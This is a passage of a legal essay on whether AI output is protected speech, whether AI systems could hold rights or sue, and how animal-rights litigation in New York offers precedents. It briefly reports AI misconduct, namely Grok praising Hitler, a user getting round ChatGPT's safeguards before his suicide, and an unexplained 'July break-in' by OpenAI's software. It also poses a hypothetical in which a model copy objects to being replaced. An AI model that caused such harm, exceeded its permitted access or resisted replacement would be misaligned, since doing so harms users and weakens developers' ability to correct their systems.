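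Judge Conway also treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. This part of the order may matter more to victims, because a plaintiff who challenges the design may never need a ruling on whether the output is speech.

She wrote in a footnote that the chatbot is not a "person", so the Bill of Rights does not protect it. She relied on a 1983 decision about Blackie, a cat whose owners asked passers-by for money to hear him talk. Nobody had claimed any rights for the chatbot, so a later judge can treat the footnote as a passing remark.

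Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately. FIRE, a free speech organisation, supported the request in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). It argued that the first rulings on a new medium have an outsized and lasting influence, and that Judge Conway had taken too narrow a view of what counts as speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had considered the question. Conway's order is still the best-known American ruling on it, but it doesn't bind other judges.

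### xAI v. Colorado

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (since renamed SpaceXAI), went to court before anyone had sued it. In April 2026 it asked a federal court to block a Colorado law due to take effect on 30 June. The law covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" and to disclose how they did so. Each violation could cost $20,000.

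xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) relies on both kinds of right. As a speaker, xAI argues that every choice it makes in developing its chatbot, Grok, is an expressive act. It gives an example from basketball. A model might associate the sport more strongly with Nikola Jokić of Denver than with Shai Gilgeous-Alexander of Oklahoma City, and so name Jokić as the best player. A developer from Oklahoma City could retrain the model on selected data until it named Gilgeous-Alexander. xAI compares such choices to a social media platform's decisions about which posts to show. It adds that Grok's users have a right to receive its answers, and cites *Lamont* to show that the source of speech need not have First Amendment rights.

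The basketball example shows that a developer can deliberately put an opinion into a model, but not that every answer expresses one. A model would still answer the question if its developer had never thought about basketball. Colorado could also have replied that it was regulating decisions. Discrimination law applies to an employer who tells a woman that he doesn't hire women, even though he is using words. xAI's better point is that the law also covered any content used as a basis for such a decision, which could include a list of interview questions or a summary of an applicant's writing.

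No known ruling deals with any of this. The US Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the department's complaint as based on equal protection, not speech. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that Colorado's attorney general then joined xAI and the department in asking the court to suspend its deadlines, because legislators might change the law. They changed it on 14 May. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that they repealed the act and passed a replacement that applies from 1 January 2027. xAI's complaint therefore challenges a repealed law, and the company would have to amend the complaint or sue again to challenge the new one.

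xAI got rid of the law without winning a ruling, but it would be wrong to give the lawsuit all the credit. Colorado's governor had expressed reservations when he signed the law in 2024, and the legislature had already delayed it once.

### Speech in one case, the machine's doing in another

Stanger and Schneier accuse AI companies of calling a model's output speech when a state tries to regulate it, but blaming the machine, the user or anyone who relied on the output when it does harm. After the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his suicide, the company invoked the First Amendment in its formal answer. In the same document, it described ChatGPT as offered "as is" and blamed the boy for getting round its safeguards. xAI told the Colorado court that every choice in building Grok is expressive, but when Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, the company attributed the posts to a code update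 that was independent of the model. Stanger and Schneier call the result "agency without accountability". They would treat words that no person chose as a product and hold the company that built the model responsible for them.

Some of this is ordinary litigation, since defendants routinely plead several defences at once. xAI's explanation of the Hitler posts was a public statement, not a legal argument.

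Words can be protected speech and still make someone liable. A newspaper's articles are speech, but it still pays damages if it libels someone. Stanger and Schneier themselves mention a Massachusetts woman whom a court convicted of manslaughter in 2017 for urging her boyfriend to kill himself. The state's highest court upheld the conviction despite her free speech objection. Treating a chatbot's words as speech would therefore make some claims harder to win, but it would not give the company immunity. If the law treated those words only as a product, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise the governor as easily as it bans lead paint, and this would most harm the people who wanted to read the criticism.

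This answer works well for a company that relies on its users' rights, because the company claims only that people may read what the model produces, not that it meant any of it. It works less well for xAI, which also argued that forcing it to alter Grok's output would alter its own speech. If Grok's answers are xAI's speech, then a false answer accusing someone of a crime is xAI's accusation. American courts can sometimes stop a party that won with one position from taking the opposite position in a later case, so winning on that theory could hurt xAI in a later defamation suit. Goldman observes that Character Technologies did not claim to be the publisher of its chatbots' words, which left its own role under the First Amendment unclear. Because it relied on its users' rights, the company could seek protection for the words without accepting them as its own.

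### From protected output to a protected machine

Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, worries that the companies' free speech defences will lead to legal personhood for AI systems. Ehrett, a lawyer who used to work for Senator Josh Hawley, wrote the Institute for Family Studies' brief, which describes the defences as implying "something very close to AI personhood". Since law develops by analogy, later advocates could build on them. For personhood to result, a court would have to protect the output, the protection would have to extend to the system that produced it, and other rights would have to follow.

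A court may well protect at least some AI output as speech. Judge Conway left the question open, and Ehrett thinks the trend in First Amendment rulings favours the companies.

Getting from there to a right that belongs to the system is much harder, because both of the companies' theories give the right to someone else. If Grok's answers are xAI's speech, the speaker is xAI, and its rights no more make Grok a person than a newspaper's rights make its printing press one. If the right belongs to the readers, the source doesn't need one. Ehrett calls protection through the company "de facto AI personhood", but accepts that on this theory the system only shares in the company's legal personhood.

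Ehrett's argument has some historical support. In 1978, the Supreme Court first protected companies' political speech for the sake of listeners, and only later settled that companies themselves have a right to it. But companies were already legal persons that could own property and sue. Before a court could recognize that Grok has its own right to free speech, it would have to decide whether Grok can hold any rights.

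A right to speak would not give an AI the other rights of a legal person. Still, a Supreme Court opinion that called Grok a speaker would help a later campaign for those rights. A judge who wants to avoid this can say explicitly that the speech right belongs to the readers or to the company.

Ehrett also fears that companies will escape liability for the harm their systems do. A broad enough free speech defence would let them do so even if no AI system became a legal person.

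### Rights for the system's own sake

The argument that an AI system deserves rights has three premises. The first is that some property, such as consciousness, autonomy or having interests, entitles anything that has it to legal rights. The second is that some AI system has that property. The third is that a court may recognise those rights without waiting for a statute. An opponent of a campaign for AI rights only has to defeat one of these premises.

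A common objection to basing rights on such a property is that rights come with duties. A New York appeals court gave this reason in 2017 when it refused to treat two chimpanzees as persons. It said that chimpanzees, however intelligent, cannot bear legal duties or answer for what they do. Babies can't either, yet they have rights. The law professor Richard Cupp, whom Ehrett quotes with approval, replies that babies belong to a human community whose members normally can bear duties. That explains why babies have rights, but it doesn't show that nothing outside that community could have them. An AI agent that can follow a contract or a court order might meet the duties test better than a chimpanzee, though it is less clear how a court would hold it to account. Ehrett wonders whether a judge would order the developer to retire the model or retrain it.

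Ehrett also objects that if personhood depends on cognitive ability, society will value people with intellectual disabilities less. This is a good reason not to use intelligence as the test, but it has much less force against using the capacity to suffer, which doesn't depend on intelligence. An advocate can also argue that having the chosen property is only one way to qualify for rights, so nobody who has rights now would lose them.

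Autonomy is the property that today's systems most plausibly have, but the word is ambiguous. The essay *Tool or Colleague?* argues that people confuse autonomy with unpredictability, though dice are unpredictable without being autonomous. It traces part of the confusion to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance". For example, treating a chess program as if it wants to win helps you predict its moves. Lawrence Solum, a law professor, suggested in 1992 that if people dealt every day with machines that seemed to have human-like intentions, courts might come to take a machine's claim to constitutional rights seriously. The essay objects that even if it is useful to treat a machine as if it had intentions, that doesn't mean it has them.

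Solum's supporters can reply that judges also infer human intentions from behaviour. That may be enough to decide what a contract means or whether someone acted deliberately, but it is a weak basis for rights. The law regularly attributes intentions to companies, and people don't generally consider it cruel to dissolve one.

Consciousness would be a stronger basis, but it is much harder to prove. Hoel and Aguirre would require a unified, lasting consciousness, and they doubt that present systems have it. The chimpanzees' lawyers could point to behaviour, such as animals recognising themselves in mirrors. A language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing about feelings, so it can describe suffering fluently whether or not it suffers. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge who wrote about AI personhood in 2024, replies that machine awareness will not look like human consciousness.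 She may be right, but that leaves a judge without a test. The claimant usually has to prove the case, so a judge who can't tell whether an AI system is conscious should rule against it. Evidence about what happens inside a model would probably help a campaign more than anything the model writes about itself.

It may also be unclear who the claimant is. Ehrett points out that a chatbot is an interface to a model that runs across many data centres. If 10,000 people use one model at once, the holder of the rights could be the model, each of the 10,000 conversations or the character that appears in all of them. If each conversation has rights, a company could quickly create a million rights-holders. If the model has them, it is hard to find the unity that Hoel and Aguirre ask for, because one conversation usually has no effect on the others. Alexander and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting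 their proposal to "suitably individuated" systems. A robot with one body and one continuous memory would presumably qualify more easily than a chatbot. The limit is sensible, but it excludes most of the systems people use today.

### Legal identity

A judge convinced that an AI system is conscious might still say that only a legislature can create a new legal person. Campaigners' best reply, from Alexander and colleagues, is that the judge wouldn't be creating one. They contrast the "fictional" personhood of companies with legal identity, which is official recognition that someone is a natural person. The United Nations defines legal identity by basic characteristics such as name, sex, and place and date of birth. A civil registry normally records these at birth and issues a certificate at death. Under international law and the laws of most states, legal identity brings basic rights, including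 life, due process and freedom from slavery. But registration doesn't create the person, so a court that protects an unregistered child is recognising someone who already exists.

Alexander and colleagues tentatively prefer legal identity to fictional personhood for some advanced future systems. Their main concern is that the law's rules should make sense together. A fictional person set up for a robot, like one set up for a river, would really be an organisation of human beings. The robot itself would still legally be a thing, and the legislature could abolish the fictional person at any time, so this arrangement would poorly protect a robot with interests of its own.

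Legal identity would also create difficulties. A registry would need a date of birth for a model that its developer keeps retraining. A right to life would conflict with the owner's power to switch the system off. Basic rights are hard to withdraw, so a court that recognised them by mistake would struggle to correct the error. The argument from coherence still depends on evidence that the system is conscious or has interests, because coherence only requires the law to classify a system correctly.

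Some advocates compare the denial of rights to AI systems with slavery. Solum found the comparison powerful but rejected it. The history of slavery does show that courts can sometimes act without a statute. In 1772 Lord Mansfield, an English judge, ordered the release of James Somerset, an enslaved man whose owner was about to ship him to Jamaica. But Somerset did not have to prove that he could think or suffer. By contrast, the US Supreme Court held in 1857 that Black Americans could not be citizens, and undoing that decision took a war and a constitutional amendment.

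### Who pays for the lawsuits

Companies keep suing because they have money at stake in how the law treats AI output. xAI challenged three state laws in about eight months. Before suing Colorado, it sued California in December 2025 over a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. In July 2026 it sued Minnesota over a ban on AI tools that undress people in pictures, which carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation.

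The company has lost in both cases so far. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge in California criticised its reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals". AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the judge in Minnesota refused in September to block the ban, mainly because xAI waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed both rulings. Neither ruling settles whether AI output is speech, and a company that expects to sue again can bring better evidence or file sooner. One win on appeal could help it challenge many other laws.

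Minnesota has also disputed both theories xAI used in Colorado. MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026) summarises the state attorney general's argument that xAI cannot sue for its users and has no free speech interest of its own at stake. If an appeals court agreed, xAI could lose without a ruling on whether the images are speech.

Nobody has a comparable financial reason to sue for an AI system's own sake. The system can't pay a lawyer, and its human supporters have no losses that a court could compensate. The developer knows the system best and has the most money, but it usually stands to lose if the system gains rights, because it might no longer be free to sell, copy or retrain the system.

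Ehrett predicts that AI rights will attract far more capital than chimpanzee rights did. So far, companies have spent that money on claims about their own rights and those of their users. This could change if a court or legislature made developers the guardians of their systems' rights, as Ehrett fears. A company could then oppose a regulation in the name of a helpless AI system as well as its own. Before hearing such a claim, a judge would need to ask whether a guardian that profits from the system can be trusted to speak for it.

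## Finding someone with the right to sue

At least one person has already asked a court to let him speak for AI systems. In March 2026 Seth Brunell filed three emergency motions against OpenAI in a Vermont trial court. He said he had found four entities, called Alara, Lyra, Kael and Ember, in the company's language model, and that a planned software change would harm or erase them. He asked the court to forbid the change without waiting for OpenAI to reply.

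Judge Daniel Richardson of the Vermont Superior Court refused the motion in *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026) on 4 March, the day Brunell filed. Richardson wrote in his order that Brunell had presumed that the four were autonomous beings with free will, that their rights outweighed OpenAI's right to control its own software and business, that they could appoint him as their representative, and that the law allowed him to bring their claims. Richardson also thought it a "substantial question" whether the chat logs showed that any autonomous entities existed.

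Filling these gaps would not have been enough, because Brunell isn't a lawyer and was trying to assert someone else's rights. Vermont judges are just as strict when those rights belong to a human. In *Matt Gosselin v. State of Vermont et al*, a Vermont court held that a man could not sue over his friend's discharge from a nursing home. Another Vermont order, in a mother's lawsuit on behalf of her injured child, cites a 2023 ruling that even a guardian needs a lawyer to represent a ward in court.

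Brunell also said that the change would cost him income. Richardson answered that a court could compensate him for lost money later, so the loss did not justify an emergency order. He offered to hold a hearing once Brunell had served the papers on OpenAI, but there is no known later ruling. The order came from a trial court and denied only emergency relief, so it is technically still open whether an AI system can have a representative in a Vermont court.

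### Standing, capacity and authority

Brunell's motion ran into three separate requirements. Standing means the plaintiff has suffered an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Capacity means the law lets the plaintiff be a party to a lawsuit. Authority means whoever runs the case has the right to act for the plaintiff. If a driver hits a baby, the baby has an injury that a court can order the driver to pay for, and the law accepts babies as parties. A parent can conduct the case as "next friend", someone who sues on behalf of a party who can't act alone. If the driver hits a dog instead, the dog can't be a party, however badly it is hurt, so its owner sues for the vet's bill.

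Federal courts take their standing test from Article III of the US Constitution, so Congress cannot relax it. Under the test, as set out in FindLaw's *Cetacean Community v. Bush*, the injury must be concrete and either actual or imminent, it must be traceable to the defendant's conduct, and a favourable ruling must be likely to remedy it. Article III doesn't bind state courts. Vermont has adopted much the same test, but some states let more plaintiffs sue, including campaign groups. The US Supreme Court held in 2024 that a group can't create federal standing just by spending money to oppose something. In 2023, California's highest court held that money a group spends countering an unlawful business practice can count as the loss required to sue under the state's unfair competition law.

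An AI system would have trouble showing an injury, because the harm has to affect an interest that the law protects. A lawyer could easily prove that a company deleted a model, but the deletion injures the model only if the model has interests. A lawyer who sues to establish that AI systems have rights may therefore have to win much of that argument before the case can proceed.

Federal courts mostly use state law to decide whether a party has the capacity to sue. For a company, that is the law of the state that created it. For most parties that are neither human beings nor companies, it is the law of the state where the court sits. In 1993 a federal judge in Massachusetts relied partly on this rule to remove a dolphin called Kama from a lawsuit, according to a concurring opinion in the Ninth Circuit's *Naruto v. Slater* (2018). If a state legislature gave AI systems the capacity to sue,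 federal judges there would probably have to accept them as parties to at least some claims. A state ban on AI personhood would probably keep them out of both state and federal courts there.

A person suing in federal court as another party's next friend must show that the party can't bring the case itself, and that they have a significant relationship with the party and are truly dedicated to its interests. Federal law allows next friends for children, adults who lack mental capacity, and prisoners. State rules vary. New York's habeas corpus statute lets one person petition for another's release from detention, and animal advocates have used it for an elephant.

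### Animals as plaintiffs

In *Cetacean Community* (2004), a self-appointed lawyer sued President George W. Bush on behalf of all the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises, who were the only plaintiffs. The lawyer said naval sonar damaged their tissues and disrupted their feeding. Judge William Fletcher of the Ninth Circuit saw no reason why Article III would stop Congress from authorising a lawsuit in an animal's name, since companies, ships and infants can already sue. But Congress had not authorised this one. The Endangered Species Act lets "any person" sue, and its definition of a person does not mention animals. A lawyer for an AI system could cite Fletcher's reasoning on Article III, but the defendant would reply that Congress has not authorised AI systems to sue either.

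The whales' lawyer had relied on a 1988 opinion in which the same court wrote that an endangered Hawaiian bird, the palila, "wings its way into federal court". Environmental groups had sued alongside the bird. They clearly had standing, so the court didn't need to decide whether the palila did, and Fletcher dismissed the line as a rhetorical flourish. A campaign for AI systems would face the same dilemma, because a court can avoid ruling on the AI if a human sues alongside it, but will probably dismiss the case if the AI sues alone.

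The next non-human plaintiff to reach the Ninth Circuit was Naruto, a crested macaque in Indonesia. In 2011 he allegedly took pictures of himself with a camera that the photographer David Slater had left unattended. The animal rights group PETA and Antje Engelhardt, a primatologist who had studied Naruto since his birth, sued Slater for copyright infringement as Naruto's next friends. Engelhardt withdrew during the appeal. PETA claimed no closer relationship with Naruto than with any other animal, so the judges found it could not be his next friend. They added that nobody could be an animal's next friend unless Congress authorized it.

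The court still considered Naruto's claim, because judges have other ways to protect a party who lacks a next friend, such as appointing a lawyer. The whale decision obliged the court to accept that Naruto had standing under Article III. He lost because the Copyright Act does not expressly allow animals to sue.

PETA's conduct shows why judges care who controls a case. After the appeal hearing, it settled with Slater, who promised a quarter of his future gross revenue from the photo to charities for Indonesian monkeys, according to the ABA Journal's *Monkey has no standing to assert copyright infringement in selfie case*. Naruto was not a party to the settlement. PETA then asked the judges to dismiss the appeal and vacate the lower court's ruling. They refused, and Duane Morris' *Ninth Circuit Recently Slams PETA Over Monkey Selfie Lawsuit* (2018) quotes their suspicion that PETA wanted to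 prevent a decision "adverse to PETA's institutional interest". Judge N. R. Smith wrote separately that nobody knows whether animals want to own copyrights, and warned that an unsuitable representative who loses can bar the real party from ever bringing the claim again.

A language model can answer that question, but its answer depends heavily on its instructions and the conversation so far, and the next friend could have written both. A judge could appoint a neutral expert to ask many fresh copies of the model the same question in different wordings, and give weight only to a wish that keeps recurring. But even a consistent answer might only reflect how the developer trained the model.

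PETA later sued over a claimed injury of its own. It had asked the US National Institute of Mental Health to install a live feed, with sound, of the macaques in one of its laboratories, and claimed a First Amendment right to listen to them. Paula Xinis, a federal trial judge in Maryland, dismissed the case in February 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No First Amendment Right to Force Government to Provide Live Feed* (2026) quotes her as saying that a listener needs a willing speaker and a "concrete, specific connection" to that speaker. Xinis found no authority for treating the macaques' sounds as protected speech, and no such connection between them and PETA. Simpson, in *PETA's Monkey Speech Claim Fails*, reports that she called the theory "boundless" because it would let anyone with an interest in animal sounds sue. She also held that the government was immune from this lawsuit. There is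 no known appeal.

Someone who has talked to a chatbot every day for a year has a much closer connection to it than PETA had to the macaques, and the chatbot's output is at least in human language. That might help the user challenge a state law that bans the chatbot. It would not have helped Brunell, who was suing a private company rather than the government.

### Which AI system is the claimant?

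Brunell gave the court four names, but it is unclear what in OpenAI's computers they referred to. Ehrett raised the same difficulty about chatbots in general. The claimant could be the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Anyone with access to the files can copy them. The claimant could also be a running copy of the model, which works on a single conversation or task. It could be a persona such as Lyra, which may depend as much on the user's messages and saved notes as on the weights. Or it could be the deployed service, such as ChatGPT, which keeps its name when the company replaces the model behind it.

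What counts as an injury depends on whether the claimant is, for example, a running copy, the weights or a persona. Ending a conversation stops a running copy but leaves the weights untouched. Deleting a persona's saved notes might end it without affecting the weights or the service. If the company withdraws the service, the weights may survive in storage.

Suppose a company plans to replace its model with a retrained version on 1 June. One copy has spent six months helping a novelist and has notes on the whole book. Another, with identical weights, answers questions from a bank's customers. A lawyer asks both about the change. The novelist's copy objects because the new version would write in a different style. The bank's copy supports the change because it keeps miscalculating fees and the new version would not.

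If the claimant is the weights, the lawyer has one client with opposite wishes. A vote among copies wouldn't help, because the company could start 1,000 more copies with the bank's instructions before the hearing. Judge Smith's worry would also apply. If the lawyer sued to stop the change and lost, the judgment would bind even the copy that never wanted to sue.

If each running copy is a claimant, the disagreement is easier to handle. Courts can appoint separate lawyers for siblings whose interests conflict, and a federal class action cannot go ahead if the representative's interests conflict with those of the class. The judge could try to satisfy both copies by ordering the company to keep the old model running for the novelist and give the bank the new one. But giving the bank's copy what it asked for would mean shutting it down. The judge would also have to decide how long the novelist's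 copy must run, who pays for it, and whether pausing it or moving it to another machine would violate the order.

If the claimant is the persona that the novelist knows, the company could load her notes into the new model and argue that the persona has survived. The novelist might disagree, and a judge has no established test for deciding who is right. If the claimant is the service, the change does not injure it, because it continues on 1 June with a better model.

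A campaigner would avoid much of this by choosing an AI agent with a single job, one long-lasting memory and weights that nobody else uses. Brunell's claim was at the opposite extreme, because he wanted to protect four characters in his own chats by stopping a change to software that many other people used. A request that OpenAI store a copy of the old weights would have cost less to grant, but a stored copy would not have let him keep talking to Lyra.

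### People, companies and states that could sue

A court may well rule on the legal status of AI in a case where the AI system is not a party. The table compares six possible litigants.

| Litigant | Usual aim | What a court could order | Likeliest reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner who claims a title through an AI system | A patent or copyright of the owner's own | The office must accept the application | The statute requires a human inventor or author |
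| Company defending itself | To avoid paying | Dismissal of the claim | The court attributes the output to the company |
| User | Money or continued access | A refund or damages, and rarely continued access | The contract allows the change, or money is an adequate remedy |
| Advocacy group | A change in policy or practice | An end to the practice | The group has no injury of its own and no authority to speak for the AI |
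| Company run by an AI system | Payment of a debt or performance of a contract | Damages, paid to the company | The other side shows that nobody validly authorised the lawsuit |
| State | Protection of its residents | Penalties and changes to the product | The state lacks evidence, or free speech or federal law prevents the order |

The litigants who can most easily get a hearing have little interest in rights for AI systems. Thaler had standing because the patent offices had refused his own applications. A company that raises an AI system's status as a defence doesn't need standing, because only the party bringing the claim has to show it.

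A company run by an AI system would sue as a company, through a human lawyer. If a developer broke a contract to supply the model that runs the company, the company could claim damages, which would give the developer a reason to keep the model available. This may be the closest an AI system can get to legal protection under present law. The right would belong to the company, though, and a developer can avoid liability by including a contract term that lets it withdraw the model.

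Advocacy groups are the most natural plaintiffs for a claim about an AI system's own interests, but they have trouble with standing even when they sue for people. Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) summarises a case in which an AI safety advocate asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company adopted safety measures. The judge found that Hunt lacked standing, but let Hunt try again on four of the five claims. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in state court in San Francisco, citing the July break-in by OpenAI's software and later reports of similar events. They can rely on California's more generous rule on standing based on a group's spending, but they want to protect people from AI systems, so a victory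 would not advance the systems' own rights.

States have the least difficulty, because statutes commonly authorise their attorneys general to enforce consumer law without showing a personal loss. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states filed separate but coordinated complaints against the company in October. These cases are about harm to people, but a legislature could use the same kind of enforcement to protect AI systems. Judge Fletcher pointed out that American law already protects animals by punishing people who mistreat them and by letting people with an interest in the animals sue. A similar statute for AI systems could prohibit certain treatment and leave enforcement to the attorney general,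 so no AI system would need standing, capacity or a next friend.

### Filing a claim without winning recognition

Starting a lawsuit in an AI system's name is much easier than getting a court to accept the system as a party. In late January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people watch. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook Mirror* describes a viral post in which an agent said it had sued its owner for emotional distress and unpaid overtime after debugging code around the clock. Artificial Lawyer's *Moltbook* dismisses an apparent lawsuit by an agent as a stunt because an agent has no legal personhood. It also points out that people write the personas that make the agents sound rebellious.

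Users of the betting site Polymarket could bet on whether a Moltbook agent would sue a human by 28 February. *Can An AI Agent Actually Sue You?* reports that the implied chance rose from 19% to about 45% within a day, and that traders worried about someone filing a meritless lawsuit to win the bet. Under the terms shown on the trade-tracking site Struct, a lawsuit counted even if a person filed it on the agent's behalf, and even if the court dismissed it for lack of standing or capacity. "Yes" cost 99.9 cents on the dollar in the last trades listed there, so traders were almost certain it would pay out. That price is some evidence that somebody filed papers naming an agent as plaintiff, but not that any judge accepted the agent as a party.

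AI agents can also do the paperwork for ordinary claims. In May 2026 JustClaim (2026), a British company, announced that agents could use its system to prepare money claims of up to £100,000 for the county court in England and Wales. The user is the claimant, and reviews, signs and pays for the claim.

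## Choosing the court

The same claim can win in one court and lose in another, so campaigners often compare courts before they look for a claimant. American lawyers can choose between the federal courts and the courts of the 50 states, and a campaign with enough money can also file abroad. Opponents call this forum shopping. Judges dislike it, but it is usually lawful if the chosen court has authority over the dispute.

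### What makes a forum attractive

A campaign that wants new law needs judges who are free to make it. Judges have that freedom where the rule is common law, though a statute can later override their decision. A constitutional ruling is harder to undo, so a judge who is unsure whether an AI system has interests may be more reluctant to rule in its favor. Quartz points out that statutory wording, which defeated the claims for AI inventors and authors, cannot settle whether AI output is protected speech.

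Under loose standing rules, a campaign can sue without having suffered an injury itself, but so can anyone else. An unprepared enthusiast can file first, lose on appeal and set a precedent that the campaign then has to overcome.

Many top courts choose their cases, so a campaign that loses in a lower court may never reach the judges who could change the law. An appeal as of right, which the higher court must hear, solves that problem, but it also helps an opponent who has lost. In Australia, a single judge accepted that Thaler's machine could be an inventor, and a higher court reversed the ruling within nine months.

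Litigants have difficulty finding a court that is both sympathetic and influential. A trial judge may be open to a new argument, but her ruling binds nobody outside the case. Lawyers elsewhere pay more attention to a famous appeals court, but its judges have more reason to worry about how a new rule would affect thousands of other people.

### How the Nonhuman Rights Project picked New York

The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American animal rights group, spent years choosing where to sue. The lawyer Steven Wise founded it in 1995 and planned to sue within ten years, but needed nearly 20. *Steven Wise Tribute, Part III*, by his colleagues Stein, Price-Wise and Choplin (2024), describes how the team studied all 50 states.

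Wise wanted to use habeas corpus, an order that makes whoever is holding a prisoner justify the detention to a judge. Lord Mansfield had issued this order for the enslaved James Somerset in December 1771, months before deciding whether Somerset had a right to be free. Wise hoped a judge would likewise assume for the moment that an animal might have a right to liberty, issue the order and hold a hearing. The animal would then not have to prove it had rights before a court would consider the argument for them.

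The team scored each state on whether it recognised common law habeas corpus, whether its courts had accepted *Somerset*, and whether its habeas statute, if it had one, regulated only procedure. It also scored whether an unrelated third party could file, whether the courts treated autonomy, liberty and equality as supreme values, and whether the petitioner could appeal against a refusal. Wise (2017), in *Introduction to Animal Law Book*, explains that the group relied on common law because it did not want judges interpreting the word "person" in a statute, constitution or treaty.

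New York scored well. Its highest court relied on *Somerset* in 1860 to free a group of enslaved people, and said in 1875 that the legislature could not curtail the writ of habeas corpus. In 1972 the same court wrote that who counts as a legal person is a policy decision, not a biological one. A New York statute also lets a pet be the beneficiary of a trust. *The Struggle for the Legal Rights of Nonhuman Animals Begins* (Wise, 2019) argues that, because only a person can be a beneficiary, the legislature made some animals legal persons when it passed this statute.

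All of the questions that Stein and colleagues list are about legal doctrine. None asks who the judges are or how they have voted.

### Four chimpanzees

In December 2013 the Project filed three petitions within a few days. Tommy lived in a cage on a used trailer lot, and Kiko in a storefront in Niagara Falls. Hercules and Leo were research animals at a state university on Long Island. Eugene Fahey, a retired judge of New York's highest court, recalls in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (2026) that in the petitions for Tommy and Kiko, the Project asked the courts to recognise a right to liberty, without alleging cruelty or asking for better treatment.

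All three petitions failed at trial. In 2014 an appeals court in Albany ruled against Tommy because chimpanzees "cannot bear any legal duties" or be accountable for what they do. According to Wise, no common law court had previously required a legal person to be capable of bearing duties. He quotes the jurist John Salmond, who defined a person as a being capable of "rights or duties", so either would be enough. An appeals court in Rochester rejected Kiko's case because the Project wanted to move him to a sanctuary rather than set him free.

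New York's rules let a petitioner try again in another county, so the Project refiled for Hercules and Leo in Manhattan. The judge ordered the university to justify the detention, and a lawyer from the state attorney general's office had to argue the case in court. Stein and colleagues call this the first time an American court applied habeas corpus law to an animal. But the judge held in 2015 that the Albany ruling bound her. A New York trial judge must follow an appeals court from another part of the state unless her own appeals court has ruled differently, so the loss in Albany had hurt the Project's chances in Manhattan before it filed there.

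The Project then brought new petitions for Tommy and Kiko in Manhattan, which gave the appeals court there a chance to disagree with the one in Albany. According to Boston University, Wise had been speaking for less than a minute when Justice Dianne Renwick interrupted to ask, "Why isn't this forum-shopping?" Her court ruled against him in 2017, again reasoning that chimpanzees cannot bear duties.

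New York's highest court declined to hear the case in 2018. Judge Eugene Fahey agreed with the decision on procedural grounds, but he wrote separately to reject the argument that animals cannot have rights because they cannot bear duties. Babies cannot bear duties either, he reasoned, yet nobody thinks it improper to seek habeas corpus for a baby. He thought the answer should depend on what kind of being the animal is. His opinion was not binding, but the Nonhuman Rights Project has cited it ever since.

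### Happy

The Project's next client was Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for about 40 years. In 2018 the Project filed her petition in Orleans County, at the other end of the state. The appeals court for that area had recently remarked, in an unrelated case, that personhood "can and sometimes does attach to nonhuman entities like corporations or animals". A judge in Orleans County issued the first habeas order for an elephant. The case then moved to the Bronx, where the judge heard three days of argument and found that Happy "may be entitled to liberty". But she dismissed the petition because the Bronx falls under the Manhattan appeals court, and she had to follow that court's chimpanzee ruling.

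New York's highest court agreed to hear Happy's appeal, which E&E News considered significant in itself because the court takes so few cases. In June 2022 it ruled against her, five to two. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote for the majority in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022) that habeas corpus protects human beings "because they are humans", regardless of an elephant's abilities.

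DiFiore also reasoned that legal persons usually have duties as well as rights, and that animals cannot have duties, either individually or collectively. She rejected the Project's comparison of elephants to corporations because people act through corporations, and corporations have duties and cannot use habeas corpus. The Project wanted Happy moved to a sanctuary, which she considered another form of captivity. She also feared a flood of petitions on behalf of pigs, dogs and laboratory animals, with no clear standard for deciding which species qualify or who may speak for them.

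Judge Rowan Wilson replied in dissent that the majority had confused those who can confer rights with those who can hold them. He argued that people regularly give rights to animals, even though an elephant can't give rights to people. He also objected that "this has never been done before" is an argument against all progress, and gave examples of judges who had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people and to release wives from their husbands' control. Judge Jenny Rivera would have gone further and held that Happy was entitled to leave the zoo.

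The Project had read New York's law correctly. DiFiore accepted that the courts, not the legislature, decide how far the writ extends, but she still told the Project to take its case to the legislature. Lawyers can use questions about doctrine to find judges who have the power to change the law, but not to predict whether those judges will want to use it.

### From New York to Hawaii

In *Lamenting a Loss for Happy as We Celebrate Supportive Dissents*, the Project announced that it would cite the two dissents in California, other states and abroad. The dissents helped it little in Colorado, where it sued on behalf of five elderly elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs. Habeas appeals there go straight to the state's supreme court, so the Project was certain to reach that court. But its lawyers had to contend with a statute that offers habeas corpus to "any person".

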